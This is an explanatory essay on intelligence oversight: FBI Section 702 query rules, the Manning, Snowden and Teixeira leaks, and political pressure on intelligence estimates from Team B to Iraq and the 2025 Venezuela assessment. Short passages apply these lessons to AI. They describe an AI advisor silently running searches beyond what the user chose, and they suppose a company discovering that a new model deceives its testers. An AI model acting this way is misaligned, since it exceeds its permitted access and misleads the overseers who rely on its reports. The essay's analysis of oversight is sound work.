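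Requiring a warrant for FBI searches about Americans has become more practical as the number of searches has fallen. A court could not have handled hundreds of thousands of applications a year. Most proposals would let the FBI check first whether an American had been in contact with a target, and in 2025 only 28% of searches returned anything. On that basis, about 2,100 search terms would have needed a warrant, or fewer if one application covered several terms for the same person. That is feasible, but a big increase for a court that issued 278 individual surveillance orders that year.

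Just Security adds that requiring a warrant could fix the excessive caution, since an agent with a weak case would have the application denied instead of risking punishment. Searches meant to protect the person named are a harder problem. In 2025 the FBI recorded 786 search terms of this kind, such as those for possible victims of a cyberattack, and 3,934 for people it was investigating. A warrant normally requires evidence of wrongdoing, which investigators would not have against a victim, so a workable rule would need an exception for protective searches.

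Officials also point out that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 used Section 702 information. This is a strong argument for collecting messages from foreigners, but it has little bearing on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search them for information about Americans. More relevantly, the board's staff say officials told them that searches about Americans had helped stop several threats to life and infrastructure. The public version of their report doesn't give enough detail to judge whether needing a warrant would have hindered those searches.

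### When the software chooses the search

The FBI's written standard, which required staff to expect a search to produce foreign intelligence, was much the same before and after the big fall in searches. But the system began leaving the messages out unless staff asked for them, making staff type a reason, and sending the record to people outside their office. An organisation that connects an AI advisor to sensitive files could copy this fairly easily by excluding those files by default and asking users to say why they want them included.

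The limits on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly work by checking what a user asks. But an AI advisor with access to a database may run dozens of searches of its own to answer one harmless question. If an official asks why a trade negotiation is going badly, for example, the advisor might search the private messages of everyone who has met the other side. The official did not choose those names and may never see them, and a log of the official's question would not include them.

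The organisation would therefore need to treat each search by the advisor as a separate query, and the database should block any that the user would not be allowed to make. Requiring a lawyer to approve each search would make the advisor useless. The FBI's rule for batch jobs is a better model, because a lawyer reviews the whole set of searches and the reason for them before they run. Someone who knows how the software works should also test whether it matches the description given to the overseers, because in the 2009 case the NSA had wrongly reported to the court that the alert list was following the rule.

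## Manning, Snowden and Teixeira: leaks by people with technical access

Query rules restrain analysts who search a database in the approved way, but do much less to restrain the people who maintain it and can copy the files. Between 2010 and 2023, three fairly junior Americans each caused a major leak. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems. Chelsea Manning was an intelligence analyst on a network that let her read far more than her work required. All three took advantage of the US government's decision, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, to open its secret networks to more people.

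### From need to know to need to share

The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that agencies had kept information from each other that might have led them to the hijackers. The CIA knew in January 2000 that one of the future hijackers had an American visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. The commission argued that "need to know" assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and it wanted a culture of "need to share" instead. Congress had made much the same complaint about Magic in 1946.

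Agencies responded by connecting their databases. The State Department, for example, put many of its embassy cables on a secret-level network that hundreds of thousands of people could use, most of them in the military.

Moving secrets from paper to computer networks also removed a check. Someone has to hand over a paper document, and American rules require that person to decide whether the reader needs it. On a network, the reader can open the file directly. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the official inquiry into Teixeira's unit, concluded that relying on the person who grants access "has become insufficient" now that so many secrets are digital. Some staff in the unit believed that a clearance and a login gave them permission to read anything they could find.

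### What each job required

| | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Contractor running computers for the NSA in Hawaii | Air National Guard computer technician in Massachusetts |
| What the job required | Reports on threats near Baghdad | Access to servers, but not to the contents of the files | Access to a top-secret network, but not to the intelligence on it |
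| What they could reach | Army reports from two wars and embassy cables from around the world | Files on the NSA's own network and on a top-secret network that agencies share | Intelligence from many agencies on the same shared network |
| How long it lasted | About five months in 2010 | About ten months in 2012 and 2013 | About fourteen months in 2022 and 2023 |
| How it came out | An online acquaintance told the authorities | Newspapers published the documents | The documents spread to public websites |

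Some of Manning's access had a purpose. She later told a court that an officer had instructed the analysts to use the embassy cables in their work. But the first cable from her to appear on WikiLeaks, a website for leaked documents, was about a banking dispute in Iceland and was of no obvious use to a brigade near Baghdad.

Snowden's duties included moving large numbers of files between servers. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that he removed about 1.5 million documents. He also used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, including those of people deciding whether to hire him for another job. In March 2013 he became an analyst with a different contractor, which gave him access to more documents.

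Teixeira worked on a three-person night crew that was sometimes alone in a top-secret facility. On quiet nights, the crew mainly checked the heating and air conditioning and answered the phones. The Inspector General pointed out that technicians need access to a system to maintain it but do not need to read the intelligence on it. Teixeira's unit blurred this distinction by encouraging its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered.

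Agencies applied the need-to-know rule more strictly to people who read intelligence for a living than to the people who ran the systems. An analyst who wanted a compartmented report had to get onto an access list, while the technician who maintained the computer might be able to open the report anyway. John Cairncross had exploited a similar gap at Bletchley Park, where the strict rules for Ultra's recipients did not cover the staff who produced the decrypts. Manning doesn't fit this pattern, because reading intelligence was her job. The problem in her case was that the network had too few internal barriers.

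### Warnings that reached the wrong people

A mental health specialist recommended that the army not send Manning to Iraq, but her commanders sent her anyway. An army investigation concluded that this decision, and a later failure to discipline her properly, may have contributed to the leak, Jaffe and Nakashima reported in the Washington Post. The army also asked a six-member task force whether her superiors had missed signs that she was downloading documents she had no need to read, according to O'Brien (2012), in *Investigations*. In asking this, the army reasonably assumed that her superiors were best placed to notice.

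The army's report also found a gap in values between its leaders and Manning's generation, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Inside the Ring*. That gap doesn't explain much, since hundreds of thousands of people her age held clearances and leaked nothing. The army also can't realistically stop recruiting young people.

In Snowden's case, the doubts arose at a different agency, the CIA, where he had worked earlier. One supervisor there recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about six months. When he moved to an NSA contractor in 2009, the NSA looked him up in the clearance database that the agencies share and found nothing wrong. An entry about him appeared soon afterwards, but the NSA did not learn of it then. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of that entry. But investigators who checked his background in 2011 did not speak to his CIA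 supervisors, and by 2012 he was running computers for the NSA in Hawaii.

Teixeira's colleagues had the clearest evidence. They saw him reading intelligence in the summer of 2022 and copying some of it onto a note in September, when his supervisor told him to stop. In October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that people wondered where he had got his information, and he was again told to stop. In January 2023 a colleague caught him reading intelligence again. The Inspector General found that three people who knew they had a duty to report this to security officials deliberately did not report all of it. Some in the unit feared the officials might "overreact". If any of the three had come forward, the leak might have ended several months sooner.

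After 2001 the agencies became much better at sharing intelligence than at sharing doubts about their own staff. But warnings look clearer in hindsight, and many people argue with their managers without ever leaking anything. Suppose that ten of the 1.4 million Americans with top-secret clearances are about to leak, and that a pattern of troubled behaviour fits nine of those ten and 1% of everyone else. Investigators would have to look into about 14,000 people to find the nine. Teixeira's behaviour was a far more specific warning, since very few technicians keep reading intelligence after two orders to stop, and following it up would have taken almost no effort.

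Monitoring caught none of the three in time. Manning confided in a former hacker, who reported her. Snowden's employer started looking for him when he did not return from leave on 3 June 2013, and reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day the first newspaper story appeared. Teixeira posted secrets to a Discord chat group for more than a year before his documents spread to public sites and the FBI arrested him.

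### Protest, disclosure and showing off

Manning told the court she had wanted to start a public debate about the wars and American foreign policy. Snowden said he wanted to expose mass surveillance he considered illegal. Teixeira seems mainly to have wanted to impress his chat group, judging by what its members told the Washington Post. A court martial sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison, and she served about seven before President Obama shortened the sentence. Teixeira received 15 years in 2024. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013.

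The leakers' motives affect what could have prevented each leak. A better way to complain might have satisfied Snowden, but Teixeira had no complaint to make.

A leaker's motives don't reliably predict the harm either. A 2011 government review, reported by The Washington Times (2017), concluded with "high confidence" that Manning's Iraq documents would have no direct personal impact on American leaders there. It raised more concern that her Afghan documents could endanger informants.

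### Was Snowden a whistleblower?

In American law, an intelligence whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing to a person with authority to receive the report, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. Giving the same information to a journalist is a leak, even if it reveals a crime. By this definition, the House Intelligence Committee was right that Snowden was not a whistleblower. He says he raised concerns with more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence of this, only a complaint about a training course and an email asking whether executive orders rank equally with laws.

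The committee also argued, less convincingly, that Snowden could have complained safely. It conceded in its own review that the main whistleblower law for intelligence staff "does not explicitly prohibit reprisals", and relied on a Defense Department regulation to fill the gap. Snowden's supporters point to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained through official channels, later spoke to a reporter, and faced charges under the Espionage Act until the government's case collapsed in 2011. More fundamentally, the surveillance court and the intelligence committees would have learned little from a confidential complaint, because they already knew about the phone-records programme and had let it continue.

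Whether the leak did the public good is a separate question from whether it was legal. The best evidence that it did is that Congress ended the phone-records programme after the public learned of it. By then, the privacy oversight board's majority had found against the programme and, in 2015, a federal appeals court had ruled that it went beyond what Congress had authorised. Snowden's documents also included an internal audit that found 2,776 breaches of privacy rules or court orders in a year, many of them accidental. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when the Justice Department charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate, though Holder still thought he should face punishment.

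However, the surveillance court had dealt with the worst breaches of the phone-records rules in 2009, without Snowden's help. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the vast majority of what he took had nothing to do with privacy. The committee's summary says a Defense Department review of the documents identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them about military capabilities. The committee also pointed out that Snowden began downloading in July 2012, a few weeks after a row with his managers and eight months before the congressional testimony that he later called his breaking point.

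Snowden called the review a "parade of falsity" that accidentally exonerated him (Common Dreams, 2016). The committee did not interview him or his colleagues. It relied on officials who had read interviews with those colleagues, and the published version of the review blacks out most of its evidence of damage. The review's unfavourable account of his character and its account of the harm therefore both deserve some caution.

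The later rulings make a good case for revealing the phone-records programme, but they don't justify taking everything else. If the government's count is right, reading each document for one minute would have taken more than twelve years of full-time work, so Snowden can't have known what most of them would reveal. By August 2016, newspapers had published or mentioned fewer than one in a thousand. The journalists deserve as much credit for that restraint as he does, and it offers no protection if a foreign service obtained the rest.

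### Fewer administrators, on paper

After Manning's leak, the State Department disconnected its cable database from the shared military network. In October 2011 Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up an insider-threat programme, which monitors how staff use computers and collects reports of worrying behaviour. Snowden began downloading classified files nine months later, when many agencies had barely started setting up their programmes.

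The NSA responded to Snowden's leaks with 40 security measures. One was to require two people to be present for certain sensitive tasks, such as entering a data centre. Another was to reduce the number of system administrators, which the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said in August 2013 it was cutting by about 90%. The House committee thought a few fairly simple changes, including two-person control over copying files to portable devices, would have greatly reduced what Snowden could take or stopped him altogether.

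In 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General audited the seven measures that seemed most important for controlling people with special access. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two in part, and had failed on the other three. It had not reduced the number of users with administrator-type privileges. It didn't know how many there had been before the leak, and the spreadsheet it had used to track them no longer existed. In 2013 it removed the privileges from many users and made them reapply. It then counted the number who re-enrolled as a reduction, although it could not document the earlier figure, and the number kept rising after that. Much the same happened with staff authorised to move data on and off the network.

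The NSA told the auditors that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and called its progress "a good news story". Government Executive (2017), reporting on a censored version of the audit, highlighted the lack of a strategy or a detailed plan for completing the work. Engadget's *NSA has yet to fix security holes that helped Snowden leaks* reports that the agency's own inspector general found that in March 2018 it had still not correctly set up two-person control over its data centres.

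Monitoring has worked better for identifying leakers than for preventing leaks. In 2017 a news site obtained a secret NSA report, and the agency's records showed that only six people had printed it. The FBI arrested one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, within days of the agency learning of the leak.

Teixeira's leak came more than a decade after Obama's order. It counts against the government-wide programme, but it doesn't prove that the NSA's repairs failed, because he worked for the Air Force. The Air Force had an office that was supposed to combine reports about suspicious staff from security officials, personnel departments and computer monitoring, but his superiors never sent it a proper report. Two-person control over copying would have done little to stop his first posts, which were paragraphs he had rewritten in his own words.

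After Teixeira's leaks, the U.S. Air Force disciplined 15 people, removed several commanders and reassigned his unit's intelligence work. In *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*, it also promised to enforce need to know better, and explained that need to know and clearance are "two fundamentally distinct concepts". This distinction had been the rule for decades. The Air Force has published no evidence on whether its technicians now read less intelligence.

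### Government security for AI companies

AI companies also depend on people with technical access, including contractors, and one contractor provided the way into Claude Mythos in April 2026. A company has to protect both a model's weights and the methods used to build it. The methods can be harder to protect because an engineer can explain some of the most valuable ones in a short conversation.

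*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection for these insights, drawing on the judgements of 20 experts. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 might stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Measures against insider threats begin at level 3, where a company would divide its research into formal compartments, screen new staff and monitor them for unusual behaviour. Level 4 adds two-person access to the most sensitive work, limits on foreign travel and checks on people leaving secure areas. At level 5, staff would need government clearances or something equivalent, nobody could belong to more than one of the top compartments, and some employees might live on site. The study leaves companies to decide which level they need.

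It also identifies a risk that the NSA did not have in 2013. A company's own AI tools may have access to its whole codebase, and may show a user material from a compartment that the user can't enter. An AI advisor connected to an organisation's files could have about as much access as Snowden had, and it would answer questions from anybody with a login. The advisor's administrators would be another risk, since they might be able to read every question that ministers had asked it. An organisation could require two people to be present to open the logs of those questions, and could record each time they did.

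Some proposals copy government practice more directly. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest that outside auditors inspect AI models in guarded, soundproofed rooms, handing over their phones at the door. A milder option is a laptop that connects only to the company's systems and cannot export files. They were responding to two leaks. Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a message board a week after the company announced a limited release to researchers, and in January 2024 an employee of a business partner leaked a model from the French company Mistral. Companies could respond to such leaks by letting auditors only send questions to a model, but Volkov and colleagues think this is too shallow for a good audit.

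Guarded rooms would make it much harder to carry off a file as large as a model's weights. They offer less protection against trusted staff. Teixeira, for example, worked in a secure facility of roughly this kind.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, wants the government to treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Their developers would need clearances and continuous security training. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Arnold argues that a commercial company can't defend itself against a determined foreign intelligence service, and that secure data centres take years to build while models improve in months.

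Companies seem to fall short of this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading developers at roughly RAND's level 3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states. The Mythos leak suggests that even this rating is a little too high, though the leak did not expose the weights.

### Slower research and fewer alarms

Nobody has good figures for how much strict security slows research. Volkov and colleagues ask whether working in a guarded room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten, and leave the question to later work. The answer matters more for researchers who would work that way every day than for an auditor who visits for a week. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the strictest measures. Both sides mostly accepted that these measures would be burdensome and that weaker ones would not stop a state, but they differed on whether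 the secrets were worth the burden.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, an earlier RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared four ways to get companies to improve their security. Compulsory government standards would achieve the most but burden companies the most. The government could instead require good security only from companies that sell to it, or the industry could certify its own members. Both would burden companies less but would cover fewer of them or set weaker standards. Letting companies regulate themselves, with some government help, would burden them least but produce uneven results.

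Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can raise an alarm. If a company finds that a new model deceives its testers, compartments may confine that knowledge to a few people who depend on the company for their jobs. Under RAND's level 3, they would sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and under level 4 the company would review what they publish. Arnold's proposal could make it a crime for them to tell a journalist, and it includes no other way for them to raise concerns. In 2024, current and former AI company employees warned in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

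Whistleblower protection and strict security are compatible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put a protected reporting channel at level 2, before most of the restrictions that would make it necessary. The channel would need to reach someone outside the company who understands the technology and can act on a report. Mitch and colleagues designed three formal schemes, but only the one based on compulsory government standards lists whistleblower reporting among the ways to check on a company. Even under that scheme, the official who approved the model should not be the person who receives the report, or an employee with a serious concern would be in much the same position as Snowden was as an NSA contractor in 2013.

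## Team B and Iraq: political pressure on intelligence estimates

An intelligence agency can keep all its secrets and still give its government bad advice if leaders pressure the people who write it. Most of the debate about how this happens concerns two American cases. In 1976 a group of outsiders known as Team B used the CIA's secret data to write a rival estimate of Soviet forces. In 2002 US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, shortly before the United States invaded. The official inquiries that looked for political pressure in the Iraq case mostly reported finding none, but many scholars and former officials dispute that finding. The debate revived in 2025 and 2026, when the Trump administration dismissed senior analysts.

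### Four ways to bend an estimate

The crudest way to put pressure on an estimate is to order a change. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls working as a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005, when a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph that showed attacks rising, and told her to print the result for his call with the president an hour later. Orders like this leave witnesses, so they are easier to prove than other kinds of pressure. Curlee, who later worked at the CIA and the White House, thinks they may also be the rarest kind.

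A leader can get a similar result by choosing the questions and repeating them. Suppose the leader asks five analysts to study separately whether a hostile state is helping a terrorist group. It isn't, but each analyst has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one of them says yes is 41%. The leader can then quote only an analyst who said yes, without having told anyone what to write.

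The questions policymakers don't ask also matter. Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' analysis of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that no administration policymaker asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war.

Leaders can also appoint analysts whose views they already know, or dismiss those who disagree. They may then not need to interfere with anyone's reasoning.

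Finally, they can choose which intelligence to release. On 16 July 2026 President Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House declassified many intelligence reports to support him. The agencies' agreed judgement was that China "did not intend to try to affect the election". Curlee points out that one released CIA note supporting the president's claim had no date, named office or description of its sources. Readers therefore could not tell how reliable it was.

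### Who chose Team B

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding nuclear missiles quickly. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, thought the official estimates understated the danger. In August 1975 it proposed that outsiders write a competing analysis. William Colby, the CIA's director, put the board off by suggesting that it first examine an estimate already in progress. The board did so, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who by then ran the CIA, agreed. It was an election year, and President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

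There were three B teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied air defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third studied Soviet aims. "Team B" usually means the third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had headed the Pentagon's intelligence agency; Paul Nitze, a veteran official; and Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy defence secretary under George W. Bush.

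Members of the advisory board helped to select the teams. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that the choice of people for Pipes's team meant "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". Minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) support this. The team met on 18 August, before it had heard from any of the outside experts it planned to invite. It agreed to write a "lawyer's brief", and it agreed that the existing estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive.

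One-sided argument can be useful if the other side is equally well represented and a neutral party decides between them, as in a court. In the Team B exercise, the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and the body that had commissioned the exercise had already made up its mind. The official side was not a team of doves either, since it included analysts from across the government with a wide range of views, and more of them came from the Defense Department than from the CIA.

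### What Team B concluded, and how it turned out

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority over the United States and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the official estimators of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. It also complained that they understated the overall Soviet build-up by studying each weapon in isolation.

Most of Team B's specific warnings turned out to be wrong. It said the Soviet Union could have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was roughly 235. It had no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect American submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that such a system might already be secretly in use. No such system was ever found. Team B wrongly treated the lack of evidence as alarming, the opposite of the mistake Israel's leaders made in 1973, when silence reassured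 them.

The team on missile accuracy thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than officially estimated. In 1985 the CIA decided it had been overestimating the accuracy of one of the missiles concerned, the SS-19.

The CIA also made mistakes in the same direction. An internal review in 1989 found that nearly all its main estimates from 1974 to 1986 had predicted that the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces faster than it did. These errors began two years before Team B met, though critics blame Team B for encouraging them.

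Team B's defenders have a better case on method. In the 1960s American estimates had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles, so the advisory board had reason to want an outside check. Documents from Eastern European archives have since shown that Soviet generals planned to use nuclear weapons in a European war. This supports Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, but doesn't show that those leaders expected to win a nuclear war with the United States. The introduction to NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), a set of extracts from Team B's report, argues that some of the bad habits Team B criticised still harm American assessments.

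The Senate committee accepted that outside review was legitimate and that the B teams had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It found the official estimate's discussion of Soviet aims "too brief to be useful". Team B also sensibly recommended that each major estimate include a review of how estimates from the previous two to ten years had turned out, written by analysts who had not worked on those estimates. Such a review would also have caught Team B's own mistakes.

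Senator Gary Hart, a member of the committee, was much harsher, calling the exercise a "camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He thought it had intimidated people with more balanced views.

Both Bush and the board's chairman had ordered secrecy, but details reached the press several times. In December 1976 the *New York Times* reported a claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The committee called this incorrect and did not find out who had leaked the details. The CIA's minutes show that earlier that month, Team B had discussed how to reach a wider audience. Pipes wanted the board to make the report as widely available as possible, while Wolfowitz worried that someone would leak distorted extracts to discredit it. The members wanted publicity, but that doesn't prove that any of them leaked. The public heard that the CIA had been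 too soft on the Soviet Union but could not check this against the official estimate or Team B's report, because both were secret.

### An estimate in three weeks

In September 2002 President George W. Bush was seeking authority from Congress to go to war with Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* points out that the intelligence agencies had no up-to-date estimate of all Iraq's weapons programmes, and that Congress, not the administration, asked for one. Vice President Dick Cheney had already said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing nuclear ones. The estimate therefore can't have been what first persuaded the administration, and the analysts who wrote it knew which answer the White House expected.

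US intelligence analysts finished the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons on 1 October 2002, about three weeks after senators requested it. Estimates usually took four to eight weeks. The Iraq estimate said that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in March 2003, American inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

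The estimate recorded disagreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's best experts on uranium centrifuges, thought that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for centrifuges. The department still supported the estimate's overall judgement that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. One of its analysts later told an inquiry that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say otherwise, according to the Arms Control Association.

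Every member of Congress could read the full estimate, more than 90 pages long, in a guarded room. Congressional aides told the *Washington Post* in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, was one of those who did. He later said that the doubts and dissents had struck him, and he voted against the war.

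On 4 October the CIA released a short public version that dropped many of the qualifying phrases. The agency mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that the Energy Department was among them.

### Curveball

The judgement about biological weapons depended heavily on one Iraqi engineer, who had arrived in Germany in 1999 and said he had worked on mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. American intelligence officials called him Curveball. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him and passed on only its own accounts of what he said. The Pentagon's intelligence agency sent out nearly 100 reports based on these accounts without trying to check whether he was reliable.

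Analysts therefore read many of Curveball's reports but very little about the man himself. The one American known to have met him before the war, a medical specialist from the Defense Department, suspected that he had a drinking problem. In the autumn of 2002 a German official warned a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be unstable and might have made the story up. These doubts circulated mainly among the people who handle sources. They did not reach most of the analysts who relied on him, or Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, who used the story in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003. When the medical specialist raised concerns the day before the speech, a CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said.

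Secrecy explains only part of this failure. Some weapons analysts knew of warning signs before October 2002 but gave them too little weight. Cirincione (2005), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that after the invasion the CIA moved two analysts out of their jobs for "causing waves" when they questioned Curveball's reliability. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had invented the laboratories.

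Britain made a similar mistake by restricting access to intelligence. In September 2002 its foreign intelligence service, MI6, received a report that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. The report was so sensitive that the Defence Ministry's weapons experts could not see it. When some of them had doubts about the dossier the government was about to publish, senior officials told them that the report settled the matter. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source.

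### The Pentagon's own analysis

Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's head of policy, had a few of his staff reexamine the CIA's reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They concluded that the two had a close relationship. The CIA knew the two had been in contact but didn't think this amounted to an alliance. Critics often call this operation the Office of Special Plans, but that was a separate office under Feith. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon aide's prewar work faulted* describes that office as drafting plans for the war.

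Feith's staff presented their findings to George Tenet, the CIA's director, in August 2002 and to White House officials in September. The White House version included a slide criticizing the intelligence agencies' methods. The staff had left that slide out when they briefed Tenet, so the CIA could not answer the criticism.

In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the work of Feith's office was lawful and authorised, but that some of it was "inappropriate". The Office of Senator Carl Levin (2007) released the full report and quoted its finding that Feith's office had circulated "alternative intelligence assessments" that conflicted with the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that the verdict would discourage officials "from asking tough questions about the quality of CIA work". His successor, Eric Edelman, called the project "an exercise in alternative thinking", according to The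 New York Sun's *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal*.

Feith was right that policymakers must be free to challenge the CIA. But a challenge improves an estimate only if the analysts who wrote it can hear the challenge and reply. Feith's office did worse by that standard than Team B, which at least met its opponents face to face.

### What the inquiries found

Four official inquiries dealt with pressure or distortion, and each had limits on what it examined.

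| Inquiry | Finding | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate intelligence committee, July 2004 | Groupthink; no evidence that officials tried to pressure analysts on Iraq's weapons | How officials used the intelligence, which it postponed |
| Butler review (UK), July 2004 | No deliberate distortion, but the government's dossier stretched the evidence to its limits | The political decision to go to war |
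| Silberman-Robb Commission, March 2005 | No analyst changed a judgement under pressure, but the climate discouraged doubt | How policymakers used the intelligence |
| Pentagon inspector general, February 2007 | Feith's office acted legally but in part inappropriately | The CIA's own work |

The Senate committee agreed unanimously on the agencies' mistakes but disagreed about their cause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, Republicans stressed that no analyst had complained of pressure, while Democrats declared a "major disagreement". Three Democrats wrote that officials had repeatedly told analysts to revise their judgements. They cited the CIA ombudsman responsible for hearing complaints of politicization, who said the "hammering" of analysts over Iraq was the worst he had seen in 32 years. In 2008 the committee completed the postponed part of its inquiry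 and found that the administration's statements about Iraq's weapons had generally matched the intelligence at the time, but that its claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda had not.

The Silberman-Robb Commission, which President Bush set up under a judge, Laurence Silberman, and a former senator, Charles Robb, had no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the estimates. Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, had complained of a similar gap in the Senate's first report. She said that officials' demands for raw intelligence and the separate Pentagon cell were hard to explain except as pressure (Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

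Lord Butler, a former head of Britain's civil service, thought that MI6 should have shown the withdrawn report to the Defence Ministry's experts. He also recommended that the chairman of the committee that writes Britain's intelligence estimates should be "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in his last job. An official who wants no further promotion has less to fear from a minister. This safeguard is easier to adopt than most, but it can't stop ministers from picking somebody who already agrees with them.

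### Pressure or honest error

Scholars disagree about how much politics affected the weapons estimate. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that politics mattered less than bad analysis. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors for years, so it was plausible that he was still hiding something. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including France and Germany, also suspected this. Jervis thought that analysts should have been much less certain and should have looked harder at other explanations, but that they would probably have reached the same conclusion without pressure from the White House.

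Pillar thought the pressure was real but subtle. Analysts knew which findings the administration would welcome, and those were easier to write. He also argued that officials had already decided on war and used the intelligence mainly to win support for it. Pillar had helped write the CIA's public version of the estimate, so he had a reason to shift the blame, though he has also expressed regret for his part in it. Joshua Rovner argues more generally in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders who have publicly staked their credibility on a threat press their intelligence agencies to agree, because being contradicted by them would be too damaging.

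The inquiries asked analysts whether anyone had pressured them, but this is a weak test. Analysts who gave in to pressure may believe they were persuaded, and few will tell an investigator that they changed a judgement to please their boss.

Comparing the CIA's work on al-Qaeda with its work on weapons is more informative than comparing countries. Officials seem to have pushed harder on al-Qaeda, yet the CIA largely held to its view there and was badly wrong about weapons. This counts against pressure as the main cause of the weapons error. The comparison with other countries points the same way, but less strongly than it seems to, because their agencies shared some sources with the Americans. For example, German and American belief in the mobile laboratories rested on the same Iraqi engineer.

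The timing is some evidence that political pressure affected the estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) found that the agencies' judgements hardened sharply in 2002, and said this suggested undue influence but did not prove it. The change could be innocent if new evidence had arrived at the same time. From November 2002, United Nations inspectors searched hundreds of Iraqi sites and found no stockpiles, but the agencies never wrote a new estimate. Analysts who were free to change their minds should at least have become less confident, unless they honestly thought the Iraqis were hiding everything.

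The best evidence of whether political pressure changed the Iraq estimate would be its successive drafts, with the date and reason for each change, and a complete list of the questions officials asked. It would also help to know whether reviewers checked welcome reports as strictly as unwelcome ones. Judging from the public record, honest error seems to explain most of the mistake about weapons, and the political climate probably explains some of the excess certainty. The evidence that the estimate was released selectively is much stronger, because anyone can now compare the public version with the declassified judgements.

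### The Venezuelan gang

In January 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, asked whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The question went to the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who write estimates on behalf of all the agencies. Curlee, who passed the request on, says the question closely followed the wording of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. That law lets the president deport citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so a yes would have helped the administration in court.

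The council answered no in February. President Trump invoked the law anyway on 15 March, and five days later the *New York Times* reported the council's finding. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* says that on 24 March Joe Kent, chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the council's acting chairman to "rethink" the assessment. It adds that on 3 April Kent reportedly wrote that the assessment needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard and the president).

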